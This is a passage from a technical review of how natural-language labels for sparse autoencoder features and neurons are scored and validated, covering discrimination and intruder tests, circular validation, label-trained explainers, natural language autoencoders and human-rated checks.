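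Sharing a label is riskier for someone who watches a single feature to see whether a concept is present. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes two features that respond to different uses of determiners (words such as "the" and "this") but have similar effects on the model. One was active 316 times, the other 57 times, and both together only 7 times. A single label might be enough for a researcher who wants to strengthen either feature, but a researcher who monitored only the second would miss 309 of the 366 occasions on which at least one was active.

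### What detection cannot show

Detection scoring tests a label against one feature at a time, so it can't show how many other features the label would fit. McCann gives a short proof. Suppose that features $f$ and $g$ have the same label and are active on exactly the same texts in a test set $T$. A detection score $S$ depends only on the label and on which texts activate the feature, so

$$S(f, E(f), T) = S(g, E(g), T)$$

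The proof is valid but covers only the least interesting case, in which two features are always active on the same texts. No test of when they are active can separate them, and the same label may be right for both. If one feature responds to plural nouns in algebra and another to plural nouns in recipes, their detection scores can differ. A low score can show that "plural nouns" is too broad, as long as the test includes plural nouns that don't activate the feature. Ordinary text has many of these, but it seldom has near misses for rarer concepts.

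McCann also argues that automatic explainers will favour generic labels because these score well. This is plausible for software that chooses labels by score, but it can't explain the repeats in this collection, where people wrote the labels for a different purpose.

### Testing a label against its neighbours

McCann's remedy, discrimination scoring, tests whether a label can separate a feature from the ones most like it:

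1. The software finds the $k$ features whose active texts overlap most with those of $f$. These are its neighbours, $\mathcal{D}(f)$.
2. For each neighbour $g$, it collects pairs of texts. One text, $t^+$, activates $f$ but not $g$, and the other, $t^-$, activates $g$ but not $f$.
3. Given only the label of $f$, a scorer $J$ estimates the probability that each text activates the feature.
4. The score is the share of pairs in which $t^+$ gets the higher probability, averaged over the neighbours:

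$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{D}(f)} \mathbb{E}_{(t^+,\,t^-)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{J(t^+, E(f)) > J(t^-, E(f))\}\Big]$$

For the algebra feature, $t^+$ might be "both equations have two solutions" and $t^-$ might be "chop the onions and carrots". The label "plural nouns" fits both texts, so the scorer can only guess and the score should be about 0.5. "Plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1. The formula needs a small correction because it counts a tie, such as a rating of 0.9 for both texts, as 0 instead of 0.5.

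McCann proposes eight neighbours with four pairs each, so the scorer would have to read 64 texts. McCann estimates that this would cost roughly 32 times as much as a detection score. That estimate seems too high, because Paulo and colleagues' cost estimates for detection assumed 100 snippets per feature.

McCann did not run the test, but EleutherAI had tried a similar one on machine-written labels in 2024. It took the inactive snippets from the top examples of the ten features with the most similar decoder directions. Balanced accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to about chance, and recovered as the features chosen became less similar. Part of the fall may be spurious, because similar features are often active on the same text and EleutherAI did not remove snippets that activated both. The test could therefore mark a correct answer as wrong. McCann's second step fixes this by requiring that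 $f$ be inactive on $t^-$.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, argue that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to ignore features with several meanings. They try to prove a label wrong by searching, without reference to other features, for "close negative" sentences, which resemble the activating text but do not activate the feature. They also divide each label into structured components and refine it step by step, exploring alternatives as branches of a tree. Both changes improved the labels, and the harder test exposed biases in existing labelling methods.

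McCann treats overly broad labels and shared labels as separate problems, but discrimination scoring mostly detects the first. If a label fits a text that activates only the neighbour, it is too broad for the feature. If two features are always active together and the same label describes both exactly, there are no pairs to test. The main advantage of McCann's method is that it finds near misses systematically. It could also catch errors in labels used for only one feature. For Kim and colleagues' "sta" and "state" features, a label that mentioned only the prefix would fit both "station" and "state", so it would not distinguish the two features.

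The result will depend on how the software chooses the neighbours. When either of the two determiner features was active, both were active only 1.9 per cent of the time, so a search by shared activity would probably not pair them. EleutherAI's search by decoder direction is more likely to pair them. McCann expects labels to rank in a similar order however the neighbours are chosen, but has not tested this.

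McCann's cheaper alternative is to divide the detection score by the number of features that have the label:

$$S_{\text{adj}} = \frac{S_{\text{det}}}{|C_E(f)|}$$

A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to 0.009, even if the feature responded to every plural noun and nothing else. Slightly rewording a label would also avoid the penalty. The collection already has "promotes plural verbs" on 18 features, "predicts plural verbs" on 14 and "promotes plural verb forms" on 9, and the formula treats these as three unrelated labels.

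### Do machine-written labels repeat as often?

McCann did not measure how often machine-written labels repeat, but expects them to repeat at least as often as the experts' labels, because automatic methods see less evidence and write in a narrower style. They could instead repeat less often if only identical wording counts as a repeat. On Neuronpedia, GPT-4o mini labelled a Pythia feature "references to plural forms of nouns" and a Gemma 2 9B feature "references to plural nouns in various contexts". Both labels mean "plural nouns", but McCann's method would count them as unique.

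*SAEExplainer* avoids this problem by comparing meanings. It took 2,000 features from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, converted their labels into vectors, and checked whether features with very different directions had similar labels. In its examples, Neuronpedia's labels for such features tended to be broad, while its own were more specific. This supports McCann's expectation that machine labels often fail to distinguish features, and differences between layers cannot explain the result. But the paper gives no rate comparable to the 82.1 per cent, and the comparison comes from the developers of a rival method.

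### What "a plural-nouns feature" can mean

McCann recommends reading "the model uses a plural-nouns feature" as "the model uses one of the features labelled 'plural nouns'", which in this collection could be any of 101. This weaker claim is often enough, because a claim about a whole group of features does not depend on telling its members apart. Marks and colleagues, for example, summarise their circuits by describing groups of features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and other groups that then promote the matching verb form.

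A claim about one feature needs that feature's address and evidence that it affects the task in question. Without the address, two papers that each report a plural-nouns feature in Gemma 2 2B may be describing different features, and switching off the first paper's feature may have no effect on the behaviour that the second paper explains.

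## Labels reused as training data and answer keys

Several groups have used Neuronpedia's labels to train new labelling models and then to score those models' answers. A shared or over-broad label does limited harm as long as someone still looks at the feature behind it. But when the label is the answer key, a model loses marks for describing a feature correctly if the label is wrong.

### A model that labels features from their directions

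In 2026 Meng and colleagues built SAEVerbalizer to label features without collecting any text. It gives a language model the feature's decoder direction $d_i$ and asks it to name the concept. The model, from Google's Gemma 3 family, reads a fixed prompt ending "The target concept is:". At the layer on which the SAE was trained, the software adds the direction to the model's activity $h_s$ at each of the last four tokens $s$:

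$$h'_s = h_s + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert}$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activity $h_s$ over the four tokens and $\alpha$ is 0.2, so the added vector is a fifth of that length. The later layers then run as usual, and the model writes a label of up to 15 tokens. Training changes only those later layers, because changing the earlier ones would alter the space in which the directions have meaning.

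The training data are pairs of features and Neuronpedia labels. The hand check of 200 features had shown that most such pairs were unusable, so Meng and colleagues filtered them with Qwen3 30B, an open model from Alibaba. They gave the model each label with up to 12 top-activating examples. It rated from 1 to 5 how consistent the examples were and how specific the label was, and marked which examples the label fitted. Pairs that passed went through a second, stricter round with eight examples. A pair qualified for training if both ratings were at least 4 and the label fitted seven of the eight examples. A "gold" pair needed a 5 on both ratings.

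To test the trained model, the same Qwen model compared the trained model's label for each unseen feature with Neuronpedia's and answered yes or no. The table gives the percentage of yes answers for Gemma 3 27B at layer 16.

| Training pairs | 1,000 features, training standard | 1,000 features, gold standard | 200 low-numbered features, gold standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
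| 1,500 | 36.4 | 41.3 | 74.0 |
| 12,000 | 48.1 | 49.2 | 80.5 |
| 48,000 | 52.3 | 56.1 | 80.5 |

The result is partly reassuring about the labels. The trained model is never given the text that activates a feature, yet it often produces the same description as an explainer given only that text. It cannot have memorised the answers, since 1,500 pairs are well under 1 per cent of the dictionary. Much of its information about the directions must come from Gemma itself, while it learns from the Neuronpedia labels what sort of answer to give.

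The model also responds sensibly to mixtures of directions. When Meng and colleagues added the directions for "river names and descriptions" and "overflowing", it produced "river overflow". They selected these examples, but the behaviour is hard to explain unless the model is using information in the directions.

The high score on low-numbered features does not carry over to other dictionaries. On a 65,000-feature dictionary for the same layer, which the model had not trained on, agreement was 56.5 per cent for low-numbered gold features and 65.9 per cent for gold features overall.

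### What the filter repairs

The filter removes features whose examples have nothing in common, which was the most frequent fault in the hand check. It also removes many vague labels and labels that contradict their examples. Meng and colleagues read 50 of the surviving pairs and found them generally sound, though they give no count.

But the filter uses the same kind of evidence as the explainer, without weak activations, inactive text or top logits. It will therefore pass a label that fits only the strongest examples, or one that describes what activates a feature when the feature is better described by its effect on the model's output. Judging specificity from the label's wording alone is also a poor substitute for testing the label on near misses, which are texts that resemble the label's description but don't activate the feature.

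The scores also cover only the features that passed the filter, about a fifth of the dictionary at layer 16. Agreement of 52 per cent on those features therefore amounts to about a tenth of the dictionary, and there is no agreement figure for the features that were filtered out. The trained model will still write a fluent phrase for any direction it receives, because its training data included no features without a clear meaning and so no examples of the answer "no clear pattern".

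The marking is lenient because Qwen has to answer yes if one label is a subset of the other, or if the two have "a strong direct logical/contextual association". "Fruit" would match "lemons", and "recipes" might match both. The untrained model's scores of 1 to 3 per cent show that Qwen does not accept everything, but a test with shuffled labels would have better measured how often unrelated labels pass.

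Meng and colleagues state that agreement with the reference labels does not establish "absolute correctness", that their model may inherit errors from those labels, and that they trained each version only once. In some examples, the new label looks better than the reference. For a feature that consistently peaks on the word "forever", Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model wrote "forever".

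### Errors in the answer key

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* describes Neuronpedia's labels as "ground truth". It uses them to train an explainer based on Llama 3.1 8B, to give GPT-4.1 mini an answer key for grading the explainer's answers, and to train the simulator that provides a second score.

One version of the trained explainer had an average simulation score of 0.456, compared with 0.433 for the Neuronpedia labels it had learned from. This is possible because random mistakes in the labels are unrelated to the features' directions, so a model trained on thousands of labels cannot learn them and will tend to average them out. It can learn systematic mistakes, however. If the original explainer regularly described output features by their input, the trained explainer would learn to do the same. The simulation score can reveal some of these mistakes because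 it compares predictions with real activations, but the marks from GPT-4.1 mini cannot, because a copied mistake counts as a correct answer.

The researchers also examined 100 of the explainer's answers that had received a mark of zero. They attributed 43.5 per cent to noisy or incorrect Neuronpedia labels, 11 per cent to errors by the marker, 18 per cent to features that were active too rarely to describe well, and about 27 per cent to ordinary mistakes by the explainer. The sample included only the lowest-scoring answers, so these figures don't show how many labels are wrong overall. The check also couldn't find cases in which the explainer and the label were wrong in the same way, because those answers got good marks.

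*SAEExplainer* first trains an explainer model on the same Neuronpedia labels, then trains it further on labels it generates itself. The explainer proposes several labels for a new feature, another model writes texts to fit each label, and the software runs those texts through the target model. Labels whose texts activate the feature most strongly become good examples for further training, and plausible labels that fail this test become bad examples. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the resulting labels scored 46 per cent on a test of whether texts written from them activate the feature, compared with 21 per cent for Neuronpedia's default labels and 40 per cent for labels that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote on Neuronpedia.

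Neuronpedia describes one feature as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", but a text written from that label did not activate the feature at all. SAEExplainer's label for the same feature names the Dart programming language and several parts of its library, and a text written from it activated the feature strongly. Despite this difference, Meng and colleagues' rule would probably count the two labels as agreeing, since Dart falls under programming.

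SAEExplainer's reward has its own bias because it counts only the highest activation across the texts. A label that lists many specific things has several chances to include one that strongly activates the feature, and a label that covers only part of the feature isn't penalized.

### Natural language autoencoders as writers and scorers

Neuronpedia has tried a different source of labels, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns a model's activity at one token into a few lines of text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into activity. After initial training on summaries written by Claude, the two are trained together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible.

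Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that when Neuronpedia gave the verbalizer an SAE feature's direction instead of the activity it was built to read, it sometimes produced a reasonable label, and sometimes one close to the existing label. Labeling features this way is cheaper than using a leading commercial model, and the result does not depend on which snippets the software picks. But Lin and Chanin called the work "super unscientific" and said they did not know why it worked.

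They also added three ways of scoring existing labels with an NLA:

- **nla_reconstructor** turns the label into a vector and compares it with the feature's direction. Its scores were almost always very bad, and Lin and Chanin suspect a conceptual error in the method.
- **nla_verbalizer** has the NLA describe the feature, then measures how similar that description is to the label. They rated it as working "okay".
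- **nla_verbalizer_last** uses only the last paragraph of the description. It worked slightly better, because these particular NLAs happened to put what they had to say about the token itself there. They called it "extremely hacky".

If $A(d_i)$ is the NLA's description of a feature, $z$ is its label, and $E$ is a model that converts text into vectors, the second score is

$$S = \cos\big(E(z),\,E(A(d_i))\big)$$

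This formula does not use the feature's activations. A high score means that two pieces of machine-written text are similar. Only one of the three methods compares a label with the feature's own direction, and that method failed.

The NLA's description needs checking too. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a text is enough to identify some activity, not whether the text is true. Their example is a description with two claims: that the activity occurs on words like "sorry", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activity, in which case the second could be false without making the reconstruction worse.

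Anthropic's researchers, who developed the NLAs on Neuronpedia, tested whether reconstruction favours true claims by deleting single claims about the input text. Šekrst and Geld report that deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so reconstruction favours truth to some degree. But false claims close to the real subject helped more than unrelated ones, and the rate of invented claims stayed flat during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that this rate rose in their own NLAs for three families of models, and proposed a different training signal that slowed the rise.

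*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar decoder whose texts were matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Its developer took this mostly as proof that the cycle worked, rather than that the descriptions were good.

NLAs can be useful for describing ordinary activations, the kind of input they are trained on. Anthropic's researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's activity. The model then ended its line with "mouse" about half the time. The evidence for SAE features is thinner, and NLA-based labels did no better than ordinary ones in the small LessWrong experiment.

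### What agreement between two methods is worth

Suppose that two labelling methods are each right about 70 per cent of features. How far their agreement can be trusted depends on whether they make the same mistakes:

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{agree}) = \frac{P(\text{both right})}{P(\text{both right}) + P(\text{both wrong in the same way})}$$

In the first case, the two methods make errors independently, and when both are wrong about a feature, their labels match one time in ten. In the second case, a fifth of the features have top examples that mislead both methods into giving the same wrong label. On the other four fifths, each method is independently right 87.5 per cent of the time, so each still labels 70 per cent of all features correctly.

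| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.0% | 61.3% |
| Both wrong in the same way | 0.9% | 20.1% |
| Total agreement | 49.9% | 81.4% |
| Agreed labels that are right | 98% | 75% |

Agreement is much more common in the second case, where errors are shared, but it is much weaker evidence that a label is correct. It raises confidence in a label from 70 to 98 per cent when errors are independent, but only to 75 per cent when they are shared. If a lenient definition of agreement counted half of the pairs of wrong labels as matching, the 98 per cent would fall to 92.

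The NLA is closer to the first case than SAEVerbalizer is. It reads the direction, while the existing label comes from text, and neither method learned from the other. Agreement between the two on something specific is therefore decent evidence, even though the NLA is probably the less accurate of the two. SAEVerbalizer also reads the direction, but it learned to interpret directions from the same labels used to score it. An agreement rate cannot distinguish the two cases, so someone has to check a sample of the labels on which the methods agree against the features.

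### Conclusions drawn from labels

Researchers also use labels as evidence of what a model is doing. A careful example is *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, in which Gemma 3 27B rated 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. For each quality, the researchers looked for SAE features that were active disproportionately often on summaries experts had rated well, or on those they had rated badly. They found 140 such features in layer 53 and looked up their labels on Neuronpedia.

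| Subject of the label | Features |
|---|---|
| Numbers or quantities | 36 |
| Code or markup | 21 |
| Greetings | 6 |
| Other topics with no evident relation to evaluating text | 50 |
| No label | 27 |

A generous keyword search found words related to the four qualities in only 13 per cent of cases, counting a feature once for each quality it was selected for. Many of those matches were accidental, such as "code structure delimiters", which matched on "structure".

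Either the labels or the feature selection could be at fault, but there is good evidence that the selection worked. It picked 42 to 87 features for each quality, but only 2 to 5 on average when the researchers shuffled the expert ratings. Simple models that used only the selected features also predicted the experts' ratings of new summaries fairly well.

The labels may be accurate too. They describe the features' strongest activations in a general collection of text, while the study recorded activity at the last token before Gemma gave its rating. A feature that helps Gemma write a low number would be more active on bad summaries, and "numbers" would be a fair label for it. Some labels, such as "rating scales 1-10 or 1-5", fit this explanation.

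But that cannot be the whole explanation, because the selected features contain information about quality that the rating leaves out. For fluency, a model given the probabilities Gemma assigned to the five ratings reached an agreement of 0.38 with the experts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the selected features it reached 0.56. Someone who read only the labels would wrongly conclude that the selection had failed. The researchers avoided this mistake by basing their claims on what the features predict and left open what each feature means.

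Hussein and colleagues relied more heavily on labels for their map of Gemma Scope features. Software sorted the features into clusters, and a language model named them. The researchers concluded from the result that many features are "devoted to programming and code", probably because of Gemma's training data.

This is plausible, but it assumes that errors in the labels cancel out. They may not, since two of the features that Puri and colleagues found mislabelled had labels about code. If a fifth of a dictionary's features concerned code and the explainer wrongly described one in ten of the others as code, the map would show 28 per cent of features as code. Using a second language model to name the clusters would not correct the error, because that model would start from the same labels. Counting the features that are mainly active on code would be a better test.

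*Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) used labels in a safer order. It first sorted Gemma 2 2B's features by their activations into groups for agency, events and the world of a story, then tested whether a classifier could recover those groups from Neuronpedia's labels alone. The classifier did better than chance. Because the labels came from different text than the groups did, this agreement is evidence that the labels carry some of the right information.

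### Forms of circular validation

Validation is circular when the check uses the same evidence as the label, comes from the same kind of author, or shares the label's errors. The table ranks five forms of circular validation from most to least serious. A form is more serious when it is harder for a false label to fail the check.

| Form | Example | When a false label can still fail |
|---|---|---|
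| Labels train a model, and labels from the same source mark it | Meng and colleagues' agreement score | When the mistake is too irregular for the model to learn |
| A second model's description marks the label | Lin and Chanin's nla_verbalizer | When the second model makes a different mistake or none |
| A model checks the label against the kind of examples it was written from | Meng and colleagues' filter | When the label contradicts those examples |
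| Someone adjusts labels to raise the score that then grades them | Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, players of Neuronpedia's game | When it predicts activity so badly that rewording can't hide it |
| One language model writes the label and another tests it on new text | Ordinary detection and fuzzing | When it predicts the wrong snippets, unless both models misread it alike |

The first two forms compare text with text, so the feature's activity doesn't affect the score. The third uses real activity, but only from the strongest examples. The last two do test the label, despite the scorers' weaknesses, because it has to predict where the feature is active in text the explainer has not seen. Calling detection "circular" because the explainer and scorer are both language models overstates the problem.

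SAEVerbalizer's test combines the first and third forms. The same Qwen model filters the labels and judges whether they match, so any bias in how it interprets labels affects both which ones are kept and which ones are counted as matches.

### Copied annotations in protein databases

Biologists have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because software names most proteins in public databases by copying the annotation of a similar protein. Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, checked 7,255 entries that named one of 37 well-studied enzyme functions. In three databases that relied mainly on software, the average error rate was between 5 and 63 per cent, depending on the group of enzymes. In Swiss-Prot, where experts review the entries, it was close to zero for most families. In one of the automated databases, the share of new entries with the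 wrong function rose from almost none in 1993 to about 40 per cent in 2005. One protein was labelled as an enzyme it probably isn't, and 11 very similar proteins had the same label, which suggests copying. Researchers have also tried copying labels between features. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, copying the label of the most similar known feature earned an average score of 0.59 out of 1, compared with 0.76 for the trained explainer.

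As their main remedy, Schnoes and colleagues recommend recording the evidence for every annotation. The Gene Ontology, a shared system for describing what genes do, attaches a code for the type of evidence and a reference to its source. *The Arabidopsis Information Resource in 2024* explains that one code, IEA, marks annotations inferred by software, while others mark laboratory work. The codes are not a simple ranking, because *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2023* warns that nobody individually reviews the results of some large-scale experiments, while experts carefully review many annotations that do not come directly from experiments. Neuronpedia already records part of such a code, namely the explainer and the method. It could add whether a person has read the examples, whether anyone has tested near misses, and whether an intervention has confirmed the feature's effect. The comparison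 is limited because biologists can often measure what an enzyme does in a laboratory, while interpretability researchers have no agreed way to measure what a feature means.

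## Checks that do not depend on a language model's label or verdict

Ordinary scoring uses language models both to write the label and to apply it. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) scored features without labels. They call a feature interpretable if a person can tell text that activates it from text that does not, even if no one can describe the difference.

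### Finding the intruder

Their main test, intruder detection, adapts an older task in which people look for the word that doesn't belong in a list. One trial works as follows:

1. The software picks four 32-token snippets that activate the feature about equally strongly.
2. It adds an intruder, a snippet that activates some other feature but not this one.
3. It marks the active tokens in the four snippets and random tokens in the intruder. The number of random marks is the average for the four, rounded down.
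4. A judge, who may be a person or a language model, picks the intruder.

A trial for the invented citrus feature might look like this, with the marked tokens in bold:

- squeeze half a **lemon** over the fish
- a glass of **orange** juice
- the last train **was** late again
- **grapefruit** can interfere with some medicines
- grate some **lime** peel into the bowl

The judge should pick the train. The test does not use the public label, so the feature would get the same score whether Neuronpedia called it "citrus fruit", "recipes" or "football results".

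The feature's score is the share of trials the judge gets right, averaged over ten levels of activation. Guessing gives 0.2. If a judge sees the pattern in a share $k$ of trials and guesses in the rest, the expected score is $k + (1-k)/5$. A score of 0.7 therefore corresponds to

$$k = \frac{0.7 - 0.2}{0.8} = 0.625$$

Paulo and Belrose themselves judged 105 features of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They found the intruder 64 per cent of the time, which by the same formula means they saw the pattern in 55 per cent of trials. With the strongest examples, they were right 78 per cent of the time. A third of the features scored above 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30 per cent.

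Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with human scores. It mostly scored features lower than people did, so it probably wasn't finding patterns that people can't see. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27 per cent of the time and its scores matched people's much less closely, so a low score from a weak judge is poor evidence against a feature.

The human scores also correlated with scores that do depend on labels, at 0.77 for fuzzing and 0.48 for detection. An earlier preprint, Paulo and Belrose (2025), reported 0.69 and 0.50 over 56 features. In the later comparison, a language model's intruder scores correlated with the human ones at 0.75, no better than fuzzing. Fuzzing with automatic labels was therefore about as good as label-free intruder detection for ranking features by whether people can see a pattern in them. Some of fuzzing's agreement with the human scores may come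 from the format, because fuzzing and intruder detection both show marked tokens and detection scoring does not.

### A pattern is not a label

A high intruder score shows that a feature's snippets have something in common, but not that the feature's public label describes it. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tested these two things separately. Boltz-1 predicts the shapes of proteins, so its input is a chain of amino acids instead of words. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, 17 of 141 features passed the intruder test by scoring at least 0.5.

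In a separate step, Claude described each feature, and the researchers turned the descriptions into predictions to check against Swiss-Prot and other annotations. For example, if a feature responds to amino acids that bind zinc, the histidines and cysteines that activate it should lie at known zinc-binding sites more often than other histidines and cysteines do. All 17 descriptions named the right kind of amino acid. Sixteen also made a testable claim about the amino acid's context, and 11 of those claims held up. Some of the other five may have failed only for lack of data. One zinc feature failed the intruder test with a score of 0.42, but its description was well supported.

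This comes closest of any of these studies to a laboratory check of a label, but it needs data that experts have already annotated. Such data exist for grammar and programming languages, for instance, but not for most concepts that labels describe.

The judge in an intruder test may also use less of the evidence than it appears to. Jedryszek and Crook wrote a rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted. Over 5,640 trials, the rule found the intruder 36.3 per cent of the time, compared with 34.3 per cent for Claude, and it passed 16 of the 17 features that Claude had passed. They had prompted Claude to start from the identity of the amino acids, which must explain part of the similarity.

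The same can happen with text. Anyone could solve the citrus trial from the five marked words alone. That is fine for citrus, but EleutherAI's feature for "stop" after "don't" would also get a perfect score from a judge who never noticed the "don't". Jedryszek and Crook recommend intruders that contain the same amino acid in a different context, which makes them near misses.

Paulo and Belrose also ran a variant in which all five snippets activate the feature, but one does so at a different strength, and the judge has to find it. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, the judge could only guess, and would be right about 20 per cent of the time. When four snippets came from the strongest activations and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the weak one 51 per cent of the time. A label written from top-activating examples may therefore not fit weaker ones. With one strong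 example among four weak ones, Llama was right only about 13 per cent of the time, below chance. Perhaps the strong example looked like the clearest case of the pattern and one of the weak ones looked more out of place.

### An embedding model as the judge

Intruder detection needs a capable judge, so Paulo and Belrose also developed a cheaper test, example embedding scoring. It works like ordinary embedding scoring, but with example snippets in place of the label. The software takes a new snippet $q$ and compares it with $N$ active snippets $e_i^+$ and $N$ inactive ones $e_i^-$:

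$$\Delta(q) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i}\cos(q, e_i^+) - \sum_{i}\cos(q, e_i^-)\right)$$

The score is again the AUROC, with $\Delta$ used to rank the snippets.

With an ordinary embedding model, the scores correlated with human intruder scores at 0.42, perhaps because such a model hasn't learned what the marks mean. Further training raised this to 0.78, but Paulo and Belrose took the training examples from about 300 features, from another model, that had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. The embedding model therefore learned from features that language models could already describe, and it may underrate features whose clear pattern is hard to put into words. Its correlation with fuzzing also rose, from 0.50 to 0.87. However, the training did not use the labels themselves, and the better agreement with people suggests that the model learned more than how to reproduce fuzzing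 scores.

### Paying people to look beyond the top examples

In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) used people instead of a language model to check existing neuron labels. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at images and marked those that showed the concept named by a neuron's label. The score is the correlation between the concept's presence and the neuron's activation over a whole dataset, not just the top examples. The study covers neurons in two image classifiers, so its numbers may not carry over to SAE features of language models.

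Having people rate all 50,000 images would cost about $600 per label. A small random sample is cheaper, but it will contain few images of a rare concept. The researchers therefore choose images in proportion to how much each contributes to the correlation:

$$q^*(x_i) \propto |\bar a_i\,\bar c_i|$$

Here $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$ and $\bar c_i$ is the presence of the concept, both measured relative to their averages. Nobody knows $\bar c_i$ before the ratings come in, so SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, estimates it. A fifth of the sampling is uniform, and the calculation weights each image to correct for how likely it was to be chosen.

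This method also finds images that show the labelled concept but don't activate the neuron. If 1 per cent of images show the concept, the formula is 99 times as likely to choose an image that shows it as one that doesn't, provided the neuron is equally inactive on both. If a citrus neuron were labelled "fruit", raters would see many more apples than in a random sample.

The workers make mistakes, at an estimated rate of 23 per cent, so the researchers treat each rating as evidence and not as a fact. If the concept starts with a 5 per cent chance of being present and all three raters say yes, the odds are

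$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\left(\frac{0.77}{0.23}\right)^3 \approx 1.97$$

This is a probability of 66 per cent. If two say yes and one says no, it is only 15 per cent, but a majority vote would record the concept as present.

Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that choosing the images this way cuts the number needed about 13-fold and that the treatment of ratings cuts the number of raters about threefold, which together reduce the cost about 40-fold. The main study tested 1,000 neuron-label pairs, with 180 images and three raters for each, and cost $2,160 instead of roughly $90,000. The savings depend on SigLIP recognising the concept. Where it did little better than chance, the method was hardly more accurate than uniform sampling.

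The table gives each labelling method's correlation, averaged over both image models. In the middle column, every image starts with the same 5 per cent chance of showing the concept, while in the last column the starting chance comes from SigLIP.

| Labelling method | Same starting chance | SigLIP's starting chance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.114 | 0.213 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.146 |
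| INVERT | 0.081 | 0.132 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.085 | 0.104 |
| MAIA | 0.072 | 0.113 |

Linear Explanations did best. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it was the only one of the five methods designed to fit the whole range of activations. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which use language models to write the labels, did no better than simpler methods. Oikarinen and colleagues think these two focus on the strongest activations and so produce labels that are too specific, whereas the usual complaint about labels for features in language models is that they are too broad. The researchers also suggest that methods like these two might do better on SAE features.

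Linear Explanations' lead is less secure than the last column suggests. The method uses SigLIP to choose its labels, and it gained about twice as much as any other method when SigLIP also informed the scores. When every image was given the same starting chance, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant on either model. Human ratings reduce but do not remove the circularity of using SigLIP both to choose labels and to score them.

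The ratings are also not very consistent. Agreement among the workers, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.19 for one model and 0.27 for the other. Three of the researchers reached 0.77 on a separate set of ten neurons. In a validation test, Oikarinen and colleagues found that SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per label, more than the 540 they could afford in the main study. That test used ImageNet classes chosen because they were unambiguous, which probably favours SigLIP.

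### A guarantee for the chosen label

Even a perfect judge sees only a sample of a feature's inputs. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) calculate how wrong a label can be because of this sampling alone. Their framework applies to both neurons and SAE features, but they tested it only on image models.

Suppose that a method chooses a label $\hat c$ from a list $C$ by measuring how similar each candidate's presence is to the activation of the feature $f$ on a sample $D$. Let $\text{sim}$ be the true similarity over all inputs and $\widehat{\text{sim}}$ the measured one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate on the list satisfies

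$$\big|\widehat{\text{sim}}(f,c;D) - \text{sim}(f,c)\big| \le r\!\left(f, D, \tfrac{\delta}{|C|}\right)$$

The margin $r$ depends on the measure of similarity and shrinks as the sample grows. Since no candidate's measured similarity is off by more than $r$, the chosen label can be at most $2r$ worse than the best label $c^*$ on the list:

$$\text{sim}(f,\hat c) \ge \text{sim}(f,c^*) - 2r$$

The theorem assumes that the list is finite and that the sample is drawn independently and at random from the inputs of interest, so a sample of top-activating examples doesn't qualify.

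If similarity is plain accuracy, the margin is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2|D|}}$$

With 20,000 candidate labels, 50,000 inputs and $\delta = 0.05$, $r$ is 0.012, so the chosen label's accuracy is within about 0.023 of the best. This is a weak guarantee for rare features, because if a feature is active on one input in a thousand, a label that never applies is already 99.9 per cent accurate.

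A more useful measure is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. Only inputs that show the concept count towards this. If one input in a thousand shows it, the 50,000 inputs include about 50 that count, and the margin is 0.37, which is too wide to be very useful. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 2,700 inputs with the concept, or 2.7 million inputs in all.

The guarantee also does not cover whether the list contains a good label, and it assumes that concepts have been correctly judged present or absent. If a language model makes those judgements, the guarantee does not correct its mistakes. Labels that a language model writes freely do not come from a fixed list, but anyone can treat a finished label as a list of one and test it on new inputs.

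Yan and colleagues also measure stability by resampling the data 100 times and relabelling the neuron each time. On one image model, CLIP-Dissect's most frequent label came up in 67 per cent of the resamples on average, and about three labels were needed to cover 90 per cent of them. A database could publish such a set of labels instead of a single one.

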